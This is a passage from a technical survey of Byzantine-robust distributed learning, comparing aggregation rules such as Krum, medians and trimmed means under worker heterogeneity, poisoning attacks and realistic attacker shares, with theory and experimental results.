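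Two earlier methods also use variance reduction. Byrd-SAGA combines it with the geometric median, and Byz-VR-MARINA works with any rule that meets the (δ, c) condition. Fedin and Gorbunov prove that their method converges to the exact minimum of a strongly convex loss if the batch size is at least 144cεL/μ, where c is the constant from the (δ, c) condition and μ is the minimum curvature. With a tenth of the workers Byzantine and L/μ = 100, that is 1,440c examples. For smaller batches, their proof leaves an error proportional to εσ²/b, which they believe this method cannot avoid in the worst case.

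El-Mhamdi and colleagues instead let the batches grow during training. Early on, the true gradient is usually large, so workers can make progress with noisy estimates from small batches. Near the end, the gradient is small, so the same amount of hidden bias does more harm.

Fedin and Gorbunov assume that all workers can draw from the same dataset. If honest workers at least draw from the same distribution, the server, or the honest workers themselves, can go further and remove the Byzantine workers altogether. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, do this for machines that communicate without a server. Their method runs in three phases:

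1. The machines train for a while with an existing robust method.
2. Each machine scores its neighbours' gradients on data set aside for the purpose and cuts its links to those that look Byzantine.
3. The remaining network trains as if no attack had taken place.

With high probability, the method converges at the same rate as training without Byzantine machines. The proof assumes that honest machines draw their data from one distribution and Byzantine machines draw theirs from different ones. Under this assumption, a lasting difference between two machines is evidence that one of them is Byzantine. It is much weaker evidence when honest machines hold different data, because they can then differ from each other too.

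### When the data differ

An honest worker with unusual data sends unusual gradients in every round, as a persistent attacker does. Allouah and colleagues write that the server can confuse a Byzantine worker's false gradients with the correct gradients of an honest worker that holds outlying data.

Suppose that 90 of 100 workers compute gradients of the loss ½θ², the other ten compute gradients of ½(θ − 1)², and at most ten workers are Byzantine. If those ten are Byzantine, the honest workers' average loss is lowest at θ = 0. If they are honest and ten of the 90 are Byzantine, it is lowest at θ = 1/9. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so even a record of past rounds can't distinguish them. Momentum and variance reduction don't help either, because the gradients have no noise to remove.

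The server can do no better than stop halfway, where the gradient has length 1/18, however long it trains. This is the earlier lower bound of (1/4) · f/(n − 2f) · G², which is of order (f/n)G² when few workers are Byzantine.

The limit is higher when there is no trusted server and messages may be arbitrarily late. A machine can't wait for every reply because the f Byzantine machines may never send one, so it may miss replies from up to f honest machines. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no learner can then guarantee an honest gradient shorter than 2f/(n − f) times K, where K is the largest distance between two honest gradients at the same parameters. With 10 Byzantine machines in 100, that is 0.22K, twice the limit without delays.

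### When disagreement grows with the gradient

Bounding the variance of the honest workers' true gradients by a constant G² assumes that these gradients differ by a limited amount at every θ. This can fail even in simple linear regression. Suppose half of the honest workers have the loss ½θ² and the other half have the loss (3/2)θ², for instance because their inputs have a larger scale. Both losses have their minimum at θ = 0, but their gradients are θ and 3θ, with mean 2θ and variance θ². This variance is unbounded, so no finite G² exists.

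Ruan and colleagues therefore use the looser limit already seen for inexact gradients, G² + B²‖∇h(θ)‖², which is called the (G, B) condition.

Roughly, G measures how much the honest workers disagree about where the minimum is, and B measures how much their gradients differ in scale. In the regression example, G is 0 and B² is 1/4.

A large B reduces the fraction of Byzantine workers that any method can tolerate. *Robust Distributed Learning* gives a lower bound on the squared gradient, which Ruan and colleagues quote, of order

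f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

The denominator reaches zero when f/n = 1/(2 + B²). This fraction is one half when B = 0, which is the familiar limit, and falls to a third when B² = 1, a quarter when B² = 2, and a tenth when B² = 8.

An example with four workers, at most one of them Byzantine, shows why the limit falls. Two workers have data that carry no information about the parameter θ, so their gradients are always zero. The third has the loss ½(θ − M)² and the fourth has ½(θ + M)², for some large M.

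If the fourth worker is Byzantine, the honest gradients are 0, 0 and θ − M. Their mean is (θ − M)/3 and their variance is twice the square of that mean, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 2. The same holds with M replaced by −M if the third worker is Byzantine. The honest loss is lowest at M in the first case and at −M in the second, and the server can't distinguish the two. Wherever it stops, the honest gradient has size at least M/3 in one of the cases. Since M can be arbitrarily large, no method can give any guarantee, even though three-quarters of the workers are honest and share a minimum.

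The descent inequality gives the same threshold. It is useful only if κB² < 1, and if a rule had the smallest possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), this condition would become f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The coefficients proven for actual aggregation rules guarantee tolerance of a smaller Byzantine fraction than the theoretical limit. With B² = 1 and the trimmed mean's bound from Allouah and colleagues, κB² stays below 1 only while fewer than about 11 per cent of the workers are Byzantine, whereas the theoretical limit is 33 per cent. In the earlier experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning*, training failed before a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, which also fits a threshold well below one half.

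### The error that remains

Ruan and colleagues combine noise and heterogeneity in one analysis. For smooth losses, they prove that the average squared gradient falls at a rate of 1/√T towards a floor. Without momentum, the floor is of order

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²),

and with worker momentum it is of order

κG²/(1 − κB²).

Momentum thus removes the noise from the floor but doesn't make the bound fall faster. If the loss also satisfies Polyak's inequality with constant μ, the rate improves to 1/T, and the corresponding floors for the loss itself are 1/μ times as large.

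Suppose one of 102 workers is Byzantine and the server's rule has the best possible coefficient, κ = 0.01. The workers use tiny batches, with noise variance σ² = 99, and their data give G² = 1 and B² = 1. The first formula gives 0.01 · 100/0.99, or about 1.01. The second gives about 0.0101, a hundredth as much.

The second formula leaves out constants, however, and they are large. For very small steps, the constant in the theorem without momentum is close to 1. The full theorem for momentum requires κB² to be less than 1/56, and its floor is

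56κG²/(1 − 56κB²).

In the example, this equals about 1.27, which is worse than the guarantee without momentum. Ruan and colleagues note that other choices in the proof would improve the constants, and with a constant step size the requirement relaxes to κB² < 1/28.

The factor of 56 probably comes from the proof rather than the method. The recursion shows that once the parameters hardly move, the honest variance falls almost to the heterogeneity alone. But the theorem for momentum doesn't settle the role of B, because it covers only cases where the denominator 1 − κB² is between 0.98 and 1 and so makes almost no difference.

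Ruan and colleagues show that the floors can't be lower in general by constructing examples with only two workers, both honest, and an aggregation rule designed to err. The rule returns the honest mean minus √κ standard deviations, the largest error that (f, κ)-robustness permits.

If the honest workers' losses are ½θ² + Gθ and ½θ² − Gθ, the average honest gradient is θ, but the rule returns θ − √κ · G in every round, which is the gradient of a different loss. Training therefore ends at θ = √κ · G, where the squared average honest gradient is κG². Momentum doesn't change this, because the workers' running averages differ by the same amount as their gradients.

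In an example where the disagreement comes from noise, both workers have the loss ½θ², and each independently adds +σ or −σ to its gradient with equal probability. When the signs match, the two vectors are identical and the rule must return that vector exactly. When they differ, which happens half the time, the rule errs by √κ · σ, always in the same direction. The average bias is therefore √κ · σ/2, so training without momentum ends near θ = √κ · σ/2, with a squared gradient of about κσ²/4.

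These bounds describe what can be guaranteed from the value of κ alone, and they don't apply to every rule with that κ. With two honest workers and no attacker, for example, the plain average would make no error, and neither would the median, since the median of two numbers is their average. The trimmed mean may also do much better than its κ suggests, as long as its errors vary in direction or stay below the maximum that κ permits. The earlier bounds in terms of f/n don't depend on a specially chosen rule, but they are lower whenever κ is well above f/(n − 2f). Of these, the heterogeneity bound applies to all methods, but the noise bound applies only to permutation-invariant ones, so it need not hold for methods that use worker momentum.

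### When attackers can only change labels

All these guarantees protect against workers that can send any vector, but some faults are milder. For example, a hospital whose staff mislabel scans may still run the training program correctly, so its gradient is wrong but not arbitrary. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2024) shows that the plain average can do better than robust rules against such workers if the honest workers' data differ strongly.

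To see why, let b̄ be the average of the f poisoned gradients. The plain average of all n vectors then misses the honest mean ḡ by exactly (f/n)(b̄ − ḡ), so its squared error is

(f/n)² · ‖b̄ − ḡ‖².

A robust rule's guarantee is κV, where κ is at least f/(n − 2f), or about f/n when f is much smaller than n. The corresponding factor for the plain average is (f/n)². If 10 of 100 workers have wrong labels, the factor is 0.01 for the average and 0.125 for the best possible robust guarantee. The average then beats that guarantee as long as b̄ is less than about 3.5 honest standard deviations from ḡ. When honest workers hold very different data, this standard deviation is large, and wrong labels may not push a gradient much further from ḡ than unusual data do.

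A small digit classifier shows the difference. Ten honest workers each hold images of a different digit, and an eleventh holds sevens labelled as twos. Suppose each digit has one feature, equal to 1 in its own images and 0 in all others. The model has one weight for each feature-label pair and initially gives each label a probability of 10 per cent.

The gradient for a weight is the feature times the predicted probability minus the correct answer, that is, feature × (prediction − answer). The worker with the threes sends −0.9 for the weight that links feature 3 to label 3, and 0.1 for each weight that links feature 3 to another label. It sends 0 for all other weights, because the other features never occur in its data.

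For most weights, the server receives one non-zero number and ten zeros. For weights on feature 7, it receives two non-zero numbers, one of them from the poisoned worker. The coordinate-wise median is 0 for every weight, so the model never changes. The trimmed mean with f = 1 is also 0 for most weights, because it discards the only non-zero number. On feature 7, the two non-zero numbers have opposite signs for labels 2 and 7, so the trimmed mean discards both and is again 0. For the other labels, both numbers are 0.1, so one remains after trimming. The result is an update of 0.1/9, or about 0.011, which contains no information about any correct label.

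With plain averaging, the model learns nine of the ten digits but can't reliably classify a seven as a 7 rather than a 2. The average has a squared error of about 0.008, compared with 0.09 for the median. The geometric median also works well here because the eleven vectors have the same length and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so it lies close to their average.

The median's squared error in this example is exactly one ninth of the honest variance. This ratio equals f/(n − 2f), the smallest κ that any rule can have with eleven workers. Any rule that protects against arbitrary vectors will therefore make errors of this size on some inputs.

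This is consistent with the lemma that one bad worker can control any fixed weighted average, because the lemma applies only when that worker can send any vector. In the digit example, every entry of the poisoned gradient lies between −1 and 1 whatever the labels, so it can shift the average of the eleven workers' gradients only by a limited amount.

The plain average loses this advantage if a worker can multiply its gradient by a million or feed the model inputs with enormous values, because either attack can again move the average anywhere. A server should therefore rely on the plain average only if it has good reason to trust the workers' software and inputs. Such trust is easier to justify for a few known hospitals than for anonymous volunteers.

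### Minority data

The digit example also illustrates the common objection that robust aggregation discards the data of minorities. Only one of the ten honest workers can contribute anything about threes, and a rule that follows the majority ignores it. In practice, the ignored worker might be a hospital that treats mostly children or a phone whose owner writes in a rare language. If the model serves such a group badly, the average honest loss may barely increase, so the usual guarantees don't reveal the problem.

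Part of this is unavoidable because an (f, κ)-robust rule must return the same vector as n − f workers whenever they agree exactly, as the proof of the lower bound on κ showed. A server that tolerates f coordinated attackers therefore can't also guarantee that every group of f honest workers will influence its output.

Whether a rule can ignore a larger group depends on its κ. Suppose that g workers send one vector, all the others send another, and the rule returns the majority's vector. If all g are honest, the rule's squared error is g/(n − f − g) times the honest variance, so a rule whose κ is smaller than this ratio can't ignore the group completely. With 100 workers and f = 5, a rule with the smallest possible κ must take account of any group of six or more. With κ = 1, the definition allows a rule to ignore groups of up to 47.

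A smaller κ therefore protects smaller minorities and makes training more accurate. Nearest-neighbour mixing has this effect in the digit example, where each mixed vector leaves out only one of the eleven workers. The median's squared error is 0.09 without mixing and at most 0.02 with it, depending on how the server breaks ties between equally distant neighbours. If most of the mixed vectors leave out the same honest worker, the median still leaves out that worker's digit, and the mislabelled sevens may make 2 and 7 look equally likely for a seven. But the first update moves the model towards the right label for at least eight of the ten digits, whereas without mixing the model doesn't move at all.

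The server can also keep f, the number of attackers it is set to tolerate, no higher than necessary, because each increase of one may make it ignore another honest worker's gradient.

Another reply is that workers with very different data shouldn't have to share one model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that heterogeneity is a natural reason to use personalised learning, in which each worker trains its own model but still benefits from the others. In one version, which their framework covers, worker j trains a model xⱼ with an added penalty of (λ/2)‖xⱼ − θ‖² for its distance from the shared parameters θ.

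If the worker's own loss is (μ/2)‖xⱼ − cⱼ‖², its best model is

xⱼ = (μcⱼ + λθ)/(μ + λ).

With λ = μ, the worker's model lies halfway between the worker's own optimum cⱼ and the shared parameters θ. An error in θ, whether from an attacker or from a rule that ignored the worker's data, moves the worker's model by half as much. A smaller λ reduces the effect further, but the worker also learns less from the other workers.

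## Do the rules protect training in experiments?

In experiments, robust rules easily stop attacks that send huge random vectors. Subtler attacks still do serious damage when the workers hold very different data, and which rule looks best depends largely on the attacks tested.

### The first tests of Krum

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum in March 2017 as pure theory, and the conference version later that year, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, added experiments. In one, 20 workers trained a spam filter. When every worker was honest, the filter learned faster with plain averaging than with Krum. When a third of the workers sent random vectors of enormous size, the filter didn't learn at all with averaging, but with Krum it learned as if there were no attack. With a third of the workers Byzantine, Multi-Krum did about as well as averaging did with none.

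In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier without attackers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using 1,000 workers that held different data. The model classified 86.6 per cent of the test images correctly with plain averaging, 86.2 per cent with Multi-Krum and only 46.9 per cent with Krum.

The random vectors in the 2017 experiments were a mild test, because a vector far from all the others is the easiest to exclude. Later experiments used attackers that look at the honest vectors before choosing their own.

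### Five attacks on a digit classifier

Allouah and colleagues tested four rules with and without nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with an average of its neighbours before the rule runs. Seventeen workers, four of them Byzantine, trained a network with about 176,000 parameters on MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset. The honest workers used momentum, and their data were divided so unevenly that each was likely to hold mostly images of one or two digits. Plain averaging without Byzantine workers reached 98 per cent accuracy, and guessing would give 10 per cent.

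The Byzantine workers used five attacks, which test different weaknesses:

- Hidden shifts move the honest mean slightly, in proportion to the honest spread.
- Tuned reversals are multiples of the honest mean. In each round the attacker picks the factor that moves the server's output furthest.
- Plain reversals are the honest mean with the opposite sign.
- Wrong labels leave the computation honest but make the data false.
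- Copies repeat one honest worker's vector and so give its data too much weight.

The table shows the accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Hidden shifts | Tuned reversals | Plain reversals | Wrong labels | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 10 | 51 | 13 | 87 |
| Krum with mixing | 78 | 70 | 82 | 93 | 98 |
| Geometric median | 92 | 66 | 58 | 94 | 97 |
| Geometric median with mixing | 81 | 75 | 86 | 94 | 97 |
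| Coordinate-wise median | 69 | 19 | 28 | 33 | 64 |
| Coordinate-wise median with mixing | 81 | 75 | 85 | 93 | 97 |
| Trimmed mean | 76 | 70 | 27 | 37 | 90 |
| Trimmed mean with mixing | 79 | 80 | 85 | 95 | 96 |

Without mixing, every rule's accuracy falls below 60 per cent under at least one attack, while with mixing it never falls below 70 per cent. However, mixing lowers the geometric median's accuracy under hidden shifts from 92 to 81 per cent. With bucketing, the random alternative to mixing, the worst accuracy of each of the four rules is between 36 and 43 per cent.

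Wrong labels ruin training with the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean but hardly affect training with the geometric median. The calculation with mislabelled sevens gave the same pattern. The table has no row for plain averaging under attack, so we can't tell from it whether averaging would also have worked with the wrong labels.

The proven bounds don't explain why mixing helps here. With four Byzantine workers in 17, mixing makes the upper bound on κ about three times as large for each of these rules. For the trimmed mean, the bound rises from 3.9 to 11.9, yet the worst accuracy in the experiment rises from 27 to 79 per cent. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis could explain the improvement.

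Plain reversal does far more harm to the trimmed mean than tuned reversal does. The trimmed mean reaches 27 per cent against plain reversal and 70 per cent against tuned reversal. This is surprising, because both attacks send a multiple of the honest mean, and the tuned version searches for the most damaging factor in each round. Either the search left out the factor that plain reversal uses, or the largest error in each round isn't the one that does the most harm over a whole run. In the second case, even a perfect search in every round would underestimate the harm an attacker can do.

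Each accuracy in the table is the highest the model reached in its 800 steps. A server could identify that step only if it had reliable test data of its own. The recorded accuracy would also stay high if the Byzantine workers behaved well until the model was accurate and then destroyed it.

All runs also shortened long gradients, a common way to stabilise training, and Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the robust rules.

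They also tried more Byzantine workers, but with smaller differences between the workers' data. Their plots for six Byzantine workers cover moderate and slight differences, and those for eight cover only slight ones. No plot covers the most difficult combination, in which the data differ greatly and more than a third of the workers are Byzantine.

### The same rules on photographs

On CIFAR-10, Allouah and colleagues compared mixing with bucketing, again with 17 workers. They tested bucketing with the coordinate-wise median and with the geometric median. When the honest data differed moderately, hidden shifts from only two Byzantine workers kept the accuracy of both versions near 10 per cent, no better than guessing. When the data differed only slightly, bucketing stayed at 10 per cent with the coordinate-wise median and barely reached 30 per cent with the geometric median. Mixing did much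 better in both cases. Wrong labels were a far weaker attack, and every method reached reasonable accuracy against them.

The bucket size is a likely explanation. With two Byzantine workers in 17, the usual formula puts four vectors into each bucket, which gives five buckets, the last of them incomplete. The two Byzantine workers, 12 per cent of the total, can then contaminate up to two of the five buckets, or 40 per cent of the rule's inputs, although each clean bucket is less noisy. A trimmed mean that discards two values from each end keeps only the middle one, which is the median. With so few workers, the server can't make the buckets large without bringing the contaminated share close to one half.

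### Momentum under attack

Ruan and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of gradient noise from that of differences between workers' data. Seventeen workers trained a digit classifier with about 159,000 parameters. Noise was high when each worker computed its gradient on a single image and low when it used 64. The server used Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or one of the two medians.

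They first ran the rules without attackers:

- With very different data and low noise, momentum made almost no difference. The robust rules remained visibly worse than plain averaging.
- With similar data and high noise, the rules did much worse than averaging when the workers didn't use momentum. With momentum they came close to it.

The theory predicts this, since a running average removes noise but not lasting differences between datasets. The runs also show that a robust rule's own errors can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Allouah and colleagues' table compares the rules under attack only with averaging without an attack, so the rules themselves may cause part of the loss it shows.

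Ruan and colleagues then made four of the 17 workers Byzantine and combined high noise with very different data. Momentum improved training loss and test accuracy under wrong labels, reversed gradients and hidden shifts. Every rule still fell short of averaging only the honest workers, which a real server couldn't do. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network. The paper reports these results as curves, without a table of accuracies.

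The comparison on CIFAR-10 favours momentum somewhat, because Ruan and colleagues tried more settings with it. They tried five initial step sizes without momentum and 25 settings with it (the same five step sizes combined with five values of β), and reported the best result in each case. The digit experiments don't have this problem, because they fix β at 0.9 and use the same six step sizes for both methods. In practice, whoever runs the server also has to choose the settings before knowing which attack it will face.

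A separate experiment tested the error formula directly, using one parameter, 20 honest workers and an artificial rule that always makes the largest error its κ allows. The final error grew with κ and with B², which measures how much the honest gradients differ in scale. This confirms that the formula describes the worst rule with a given κ, but it doesn't show how close real rules come to that worst case.

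### A common test bed

Differences in set-up like these make results from separate papers hard to compare. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, write that most experimental results in the field come from custom code with its own assumptions, threat models and measures. Their open-source library is meant to fix this. A single configuration file sets the number of workers, the division of the data, the attacks and the aggregation rules, so other researchers can repeat an experiment exactly.

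The library includes most of the standard rules, along with mixing, bucketing, two kinds of clipping, and the exhaustive search for the group of vectors with the smallest top eigenvalue. *Blades* (2022), an earlier test suite, has a similar scope, but according to González and colleagues it reproduces its own paper's experiments and isn't designed for others to extend.

For each setting, ByzFL runs every attack on the user's list, records the best accuracy training reached under each, and reports the lowest. A rule therefore can't score high by resisting only the attack it was built for. In the paper's example, ten honest and two Byzantine workers train a digit classifier on data that differs greatly between workers, and the server uses the trimmed mean after clipping and mixing. This setup does well against tuned hidden shifts but loses accuracy under the other two attacks.

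The score still depends on which attacks are on the list, and adding one can only lower it or leave it unchanged. In Allouah and colleagues' results, the geometric median's worst accuracy against hidden shifts, wrong labels and copies alone is 92 per cent without mixing and 81 per cent with it. Adding the two kinds of reversal lowers these scores to 58 and 75 per cent, so the version with mixing now scores higher.

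### How many attackers are realistic?

All these experiments give the attacker a large share of the workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for federated learning, in which phones or institutions train a shared model without handing over their data. Google's keyboard app, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control a quarter of them.

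They estimate that buying and unlocking a suitable phone costs about $25, which puts the total for that many phones above $6 billion. An attacker could try to take over other people's phones instead, but would have to evade security software and keep up with changes to the app. They point out that anyone with such access could make money more easily from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share of the phones, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against that.

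Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore assume much smaller shares. They let the attacker control up to 0.1 per cent of the workers if it can only falsify data, and up to 0.01 per cent if it can send arbitrary vectors, which requires breaking into the device. Even 0.01 per cent of a billion phones is 100,000 phones. At $25 each, they would cost $2.5 million, which a large company or a government could afford.

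With these shares, they measured the following accuracies under plain averaging, in per cent:

| Dataset | No attack | False data, 0.1% of workers | Arbitrary vectors, 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

They conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The results for false data support this, but those in the last column are harder to reconcile with it. With one compromised worker in 10,000, accuracy falls by ten percentage points on FEMNIST and nine on Purchase. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a fall from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent significant, because a company could use such an attack to gain an advantage over a competitor. By that standard, plain averaging fails on all three datasets, since even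 on CIFAR-10 accuracy falls by almost four points.

Their case for simple defences is stronger. When the server used a robust rule, attacks by one per cent of the workers reduced accuracy by less than one per cent in most settings. Norm bounding, which shortens every long update to a fixed length before averaging, protected the model as well as the more elaborate rules. Limiting how much data each worker may contribute was enough to stop attacks with false data.

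The lemma about averages still holds in these experiments, but the attacker can rarely exploit it. In each round the server draws 25 to 50 workers at random from a population of thousands. If one worker in 10,000 is compromised, at most about one round in 200 includes a compromised worker, and honest updates in the other rounds can repair the damage. They can't repair it if a compromised worker sends "not a number" (NaN) and the server averages it in, because the parameters then stay NaN. A server that uses plain averaging therefore has to at least check its inputs.

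Random selection also makes some other defences impractical, such as worker momentum, which requires the same workers to return round after round. If the server draws 50 of 34,000 workers, the largest population in these experiments, each worker takes part about once in 680 rounds, and its running average would consist of gradients computed on long-outdated models. When the workers are phones, the server therefore has to rely mainly on the vectors of the current round.

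The argument from cost doesn't apply to a small group of institutions. If ten hospitals train together and one has been hacked, the Byzantine share is ten per cent, the lowest it can be above zero. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that such a group has few members, but they expect contracts and professionally maintained software to make arbitrary vectors unlikely. They found attacks with false data completely ineffective in this setting, even against plain averaging. Four years later, González and colleagues still describe Byzantine workers as a significant risk in health care and finance. The two groups disagree about how often an institution's training software will fail or be taken over by an attacker, which experiments with aggregation rules can't settle.

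The cost estimates also assume that an attacker can't simply create fake workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a service with millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it uses federated learning. When training is open to unvetted volunteers, as with Covenant-72B, no phone maker or employer vouches for each participant, so attackers pay only for the computing power and registration that the network requires.

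These experiments also cover only attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor changes the model's answers to particular inputs and may leave overall accuracy intact, so these results don't show how many compromised workers an attacker would need to plant one.

### Larger models

Most of the evidence above comes from small image classifiers. Allouah and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues trained networks with roughly 160,000 to 790,000 parameters. Covenant-72B has about 90,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these networks.

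That run showed that volunteers can train a large language model together, but it wasn't a controlled test of robustness. To measure robustness, researchers would have to know how many workers were Byzantine and what they sent, and then repeat the training without them. Each repetition takes a lot of computation for a model of that size. Lee and colleagues' timings show that a strong aggregator can run at the scale of a language model with about 134 million parameters, but they don't show how well it resists an attack.

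Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. The largest change that an attacker can hide from Krum in a single coordinate grows with √d, where d is the number of model parameters. But large training runs often use big batches, which reduce the gradient noise that hides such changes. Experiments on digit classification can't show which effect is stronger.

### What a survived attack proves

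If an attack defeats a rule under conditions where the rule is supposed to protect training, the claim of protection is false. *A Little Is Enough* refuted several defences in this way with its hidden shifts. Researchers only need to confirm that the attack caused the failure, for instance by running the same rule without attackers.

Surviving an attack proves much less, because the tests cover a tiny part of what a Byzantine worker could send. For hidden shifts, Ruan and colleagues' attacker chooses among six multiples of the honest standard deviation, so all six vectors lie on one line in a space of about 159,000 dimensions.

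In several of the standard attacks, all Byzantine workers also send the same vector, so they cannot play different roles. Tests with these attacks would have missed the flaw in the rule that picks the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, because exploiting it requires two Byzantine workers to send different vectors. If two Byzantine workers in six send the same remote vector, the average of all six stays closer to the honest vectors than to the remote one, and the rule picks an honest vector.

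A proof can close this gap because it covers every vector. In an example from ByzFL's documentation, three honest workers send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), so the honest mean is (4, 5, 6). A Byzantine worker sends the negative of that mean, (−4, −5, −6), and the trimmed mean returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5).

For the first parameter, the server discards the smallest and largest of the four numbers and averages the other two. Whatever the Byzantine worker sends, the result lies between 2.5 (the average of 1 and 4) and 5.5 (the average of 4 and 7). The error is therefore at most 1.5, and the same holds for the other two parameters. The reversed vector causes this maximum error in all three, so no other attack on these inputs can cause a larger one.

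In full training runs, experimental results rarely match the proven bounds like this. The strongest known attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a theorem gives an upper bound. The theorems for neural networks also bound the gradient of the honest loss, whereas the experiments report accuracy on test images.

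## What does giving up the average cost, and what are the alternatives?

When nobody attacks, a server that uses a robust rule usually makes less accurate updates than it would with the plain average. In every round, attacked or not, it also gives up techniques for computing sums efficiently or privately.

### Accuracy lost without an attack

Suppose all the workers are honest and their gradients follow a Gaussian distribution around the true gradient. With many workers, the coordinate-wise median has about π/2 ≈ 1.57 times the variance of the average, so the server needs about 157 workers to match the accuracy of averaging 100. A trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest tenth of the values has only about 6 per cent more variance than the average. The geometric median also has only slightly more variance than the average if there are many parameters and the noise is spread evenly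 over them, because all the gradients then lie at nearly the same distance from the centre and Weiszfeld's method gives them nearly equal weights.

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, estimate that Krum may need up to n times as many steps as averaging, because it uses only one worker's gradient. Their own rule, multi-Bulyan, combines Multi-Krum with Bulyan and runs at about (n − 2f)/n of the speed of averaging, or 80 per cent with 100 workers and f = 10. (Damaskinos and colleagues give the slowdown of Multi-Krum as the square root of a similar ratio. The square root fits the typical error after a fixed number of steps better than the number of steps needed.)

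Larger batches can make up for the extra noise. Damaskinos and colleagues trained a small image classifier with 19 honest workers. With batches of 250 images, training with the median progressed as much per update as with averaging, but with batches of 20 it never reached the same accuracy. With the rules set to tolerate four Byzantine workers, Multi-Krum took 19 per cent longer than ordinary TensorFlow to reach half of the final accuracy, and Bulyan took 43 per cent longer. Their framework was already 7 per cent slower with plain averaging, so the rules caused only part of this delay. For larger models, computing the gradients takes up more of each round, so aggregation adds proportionally less time.

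Larger batches don't help when the workers hold different data. Let f̂ be the number of Byzantine workers that the server prepares for, and f the actual number. In the example behind the lower bound on κ, f̂ workers send 1, the rest send 0, and the rule must return 0. If all workers are honest (f = 0), the true mean is f̂/n, so the rule's squared error is f̂/(n − f̂) times the variance of the workers' values.

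Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, studied this case without attackers. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extend the limit to any f up to f̂, where it becomes

κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

With 100 workers and f̂ = 10, the limit is 0.125 if ten workers are Byzantine and 0.111 if none are, so it is nearly as high without an attack as in the worst case. The trimmed mean reaches the no-attack limit exactly. The coordinate-wise median has a much higher coefficient of 49/51, or about 0.96.

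### Guessing the number of attackers

The medians need no value for f̂, but the trimmed mean, Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing do. If f̂ is too low, the protection can fail completely. Suppose three honest workers send 2, 3 and 3, two Byzantine workers both send a huge number M, and the server uses the trimmed mean with f̂ = 1. It discards the 2 and one copy of M, then averages 3, 3 and M, so the attackers can make the result as large as they like. With f̂ = 2, the result would be 3.

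Chen and colleagues prove that training can diverge when f̂ is below f, even on losses that satisfy Polyak's inequality. When f̂ is above f, the rule keeps its guarantee, but the unavoidable error grows with f̂. They tested both mistakes on CIFAR-10, using the trimmed mean and 16 workers, with the Byzantine workers sending random noise. The table shows the test accuracy in per cent.

| f̂ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
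|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one ruins the model. Overestimating it lowers accuracy only slightly when the workers' data are similar, but by up to 22 percentage points when the data are very different. With 16 workers and f̂ = 7, the trimmed mean keeps only the middle two values, so the last row also shows the results for the coordinate-wise median. A server that uses the median doesn't have to guess f, but it loses as much accuracy as one that prepares for the largest possible number of attackers.

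With very different data and f̂ = 4, the model did better with four attackers (54.6 per cent) than with none (48.5 per cent), probably because the attackers sent random noise. For each parameter, the server discards eight of the 16 values. If the four noisy values are among the extremes, it keeps eight of the 12 honest values, whereas without attackers it keeps eight of 16. Attackers who stayed close to the honest values would not improve the result in this way.

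### Adding gradients in a ring

Many training systems compute the average without a central server, using a method called ring all-reduce. The workers form a ring, and each splits its gradient into n pieces. Each piece travels around the ring, and every worker adds its own numbers to it before passing it on. Once every piece is complete, the workers pass the finished sums around the ring again.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing*, give an example of ring all-reduce with three workers, whose gradients are (5, 2, −10), (8, −4, 7) and (9, 3, 8). For the third parameter, worker 3 sends 8 to worker 1. Worker 1 adds −10 and sends −2 to worker 2, which adds 7 to get the total, 5. Over the whole process, each worker sends about twice as much data as its gradient contains, however many workers there are. A central server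 would have to receive a full gradient from every worker.

The partial sum that worker 2 receives is enough to compute the average but not the median. A sum of −2 could come from 8 and −10, which would make the median of all three values 7, or from −1 and −1, which would make it −1.

If the network connects every pair of workers, they can avoid this problem without sending more data. Each worker receives the others' values for a different 1/n of the parameters, computes their median or trimmed mean, and sends the results to all the others. Krum also needs the squared distance between every pair of gradients. Each distance is a sum over the parameters, so each worker can compute its part of every distance, and the workers can add up the parts by ordinary all-reduce. For 100 workers, this adds only 4,950 numbers, one for each pair.

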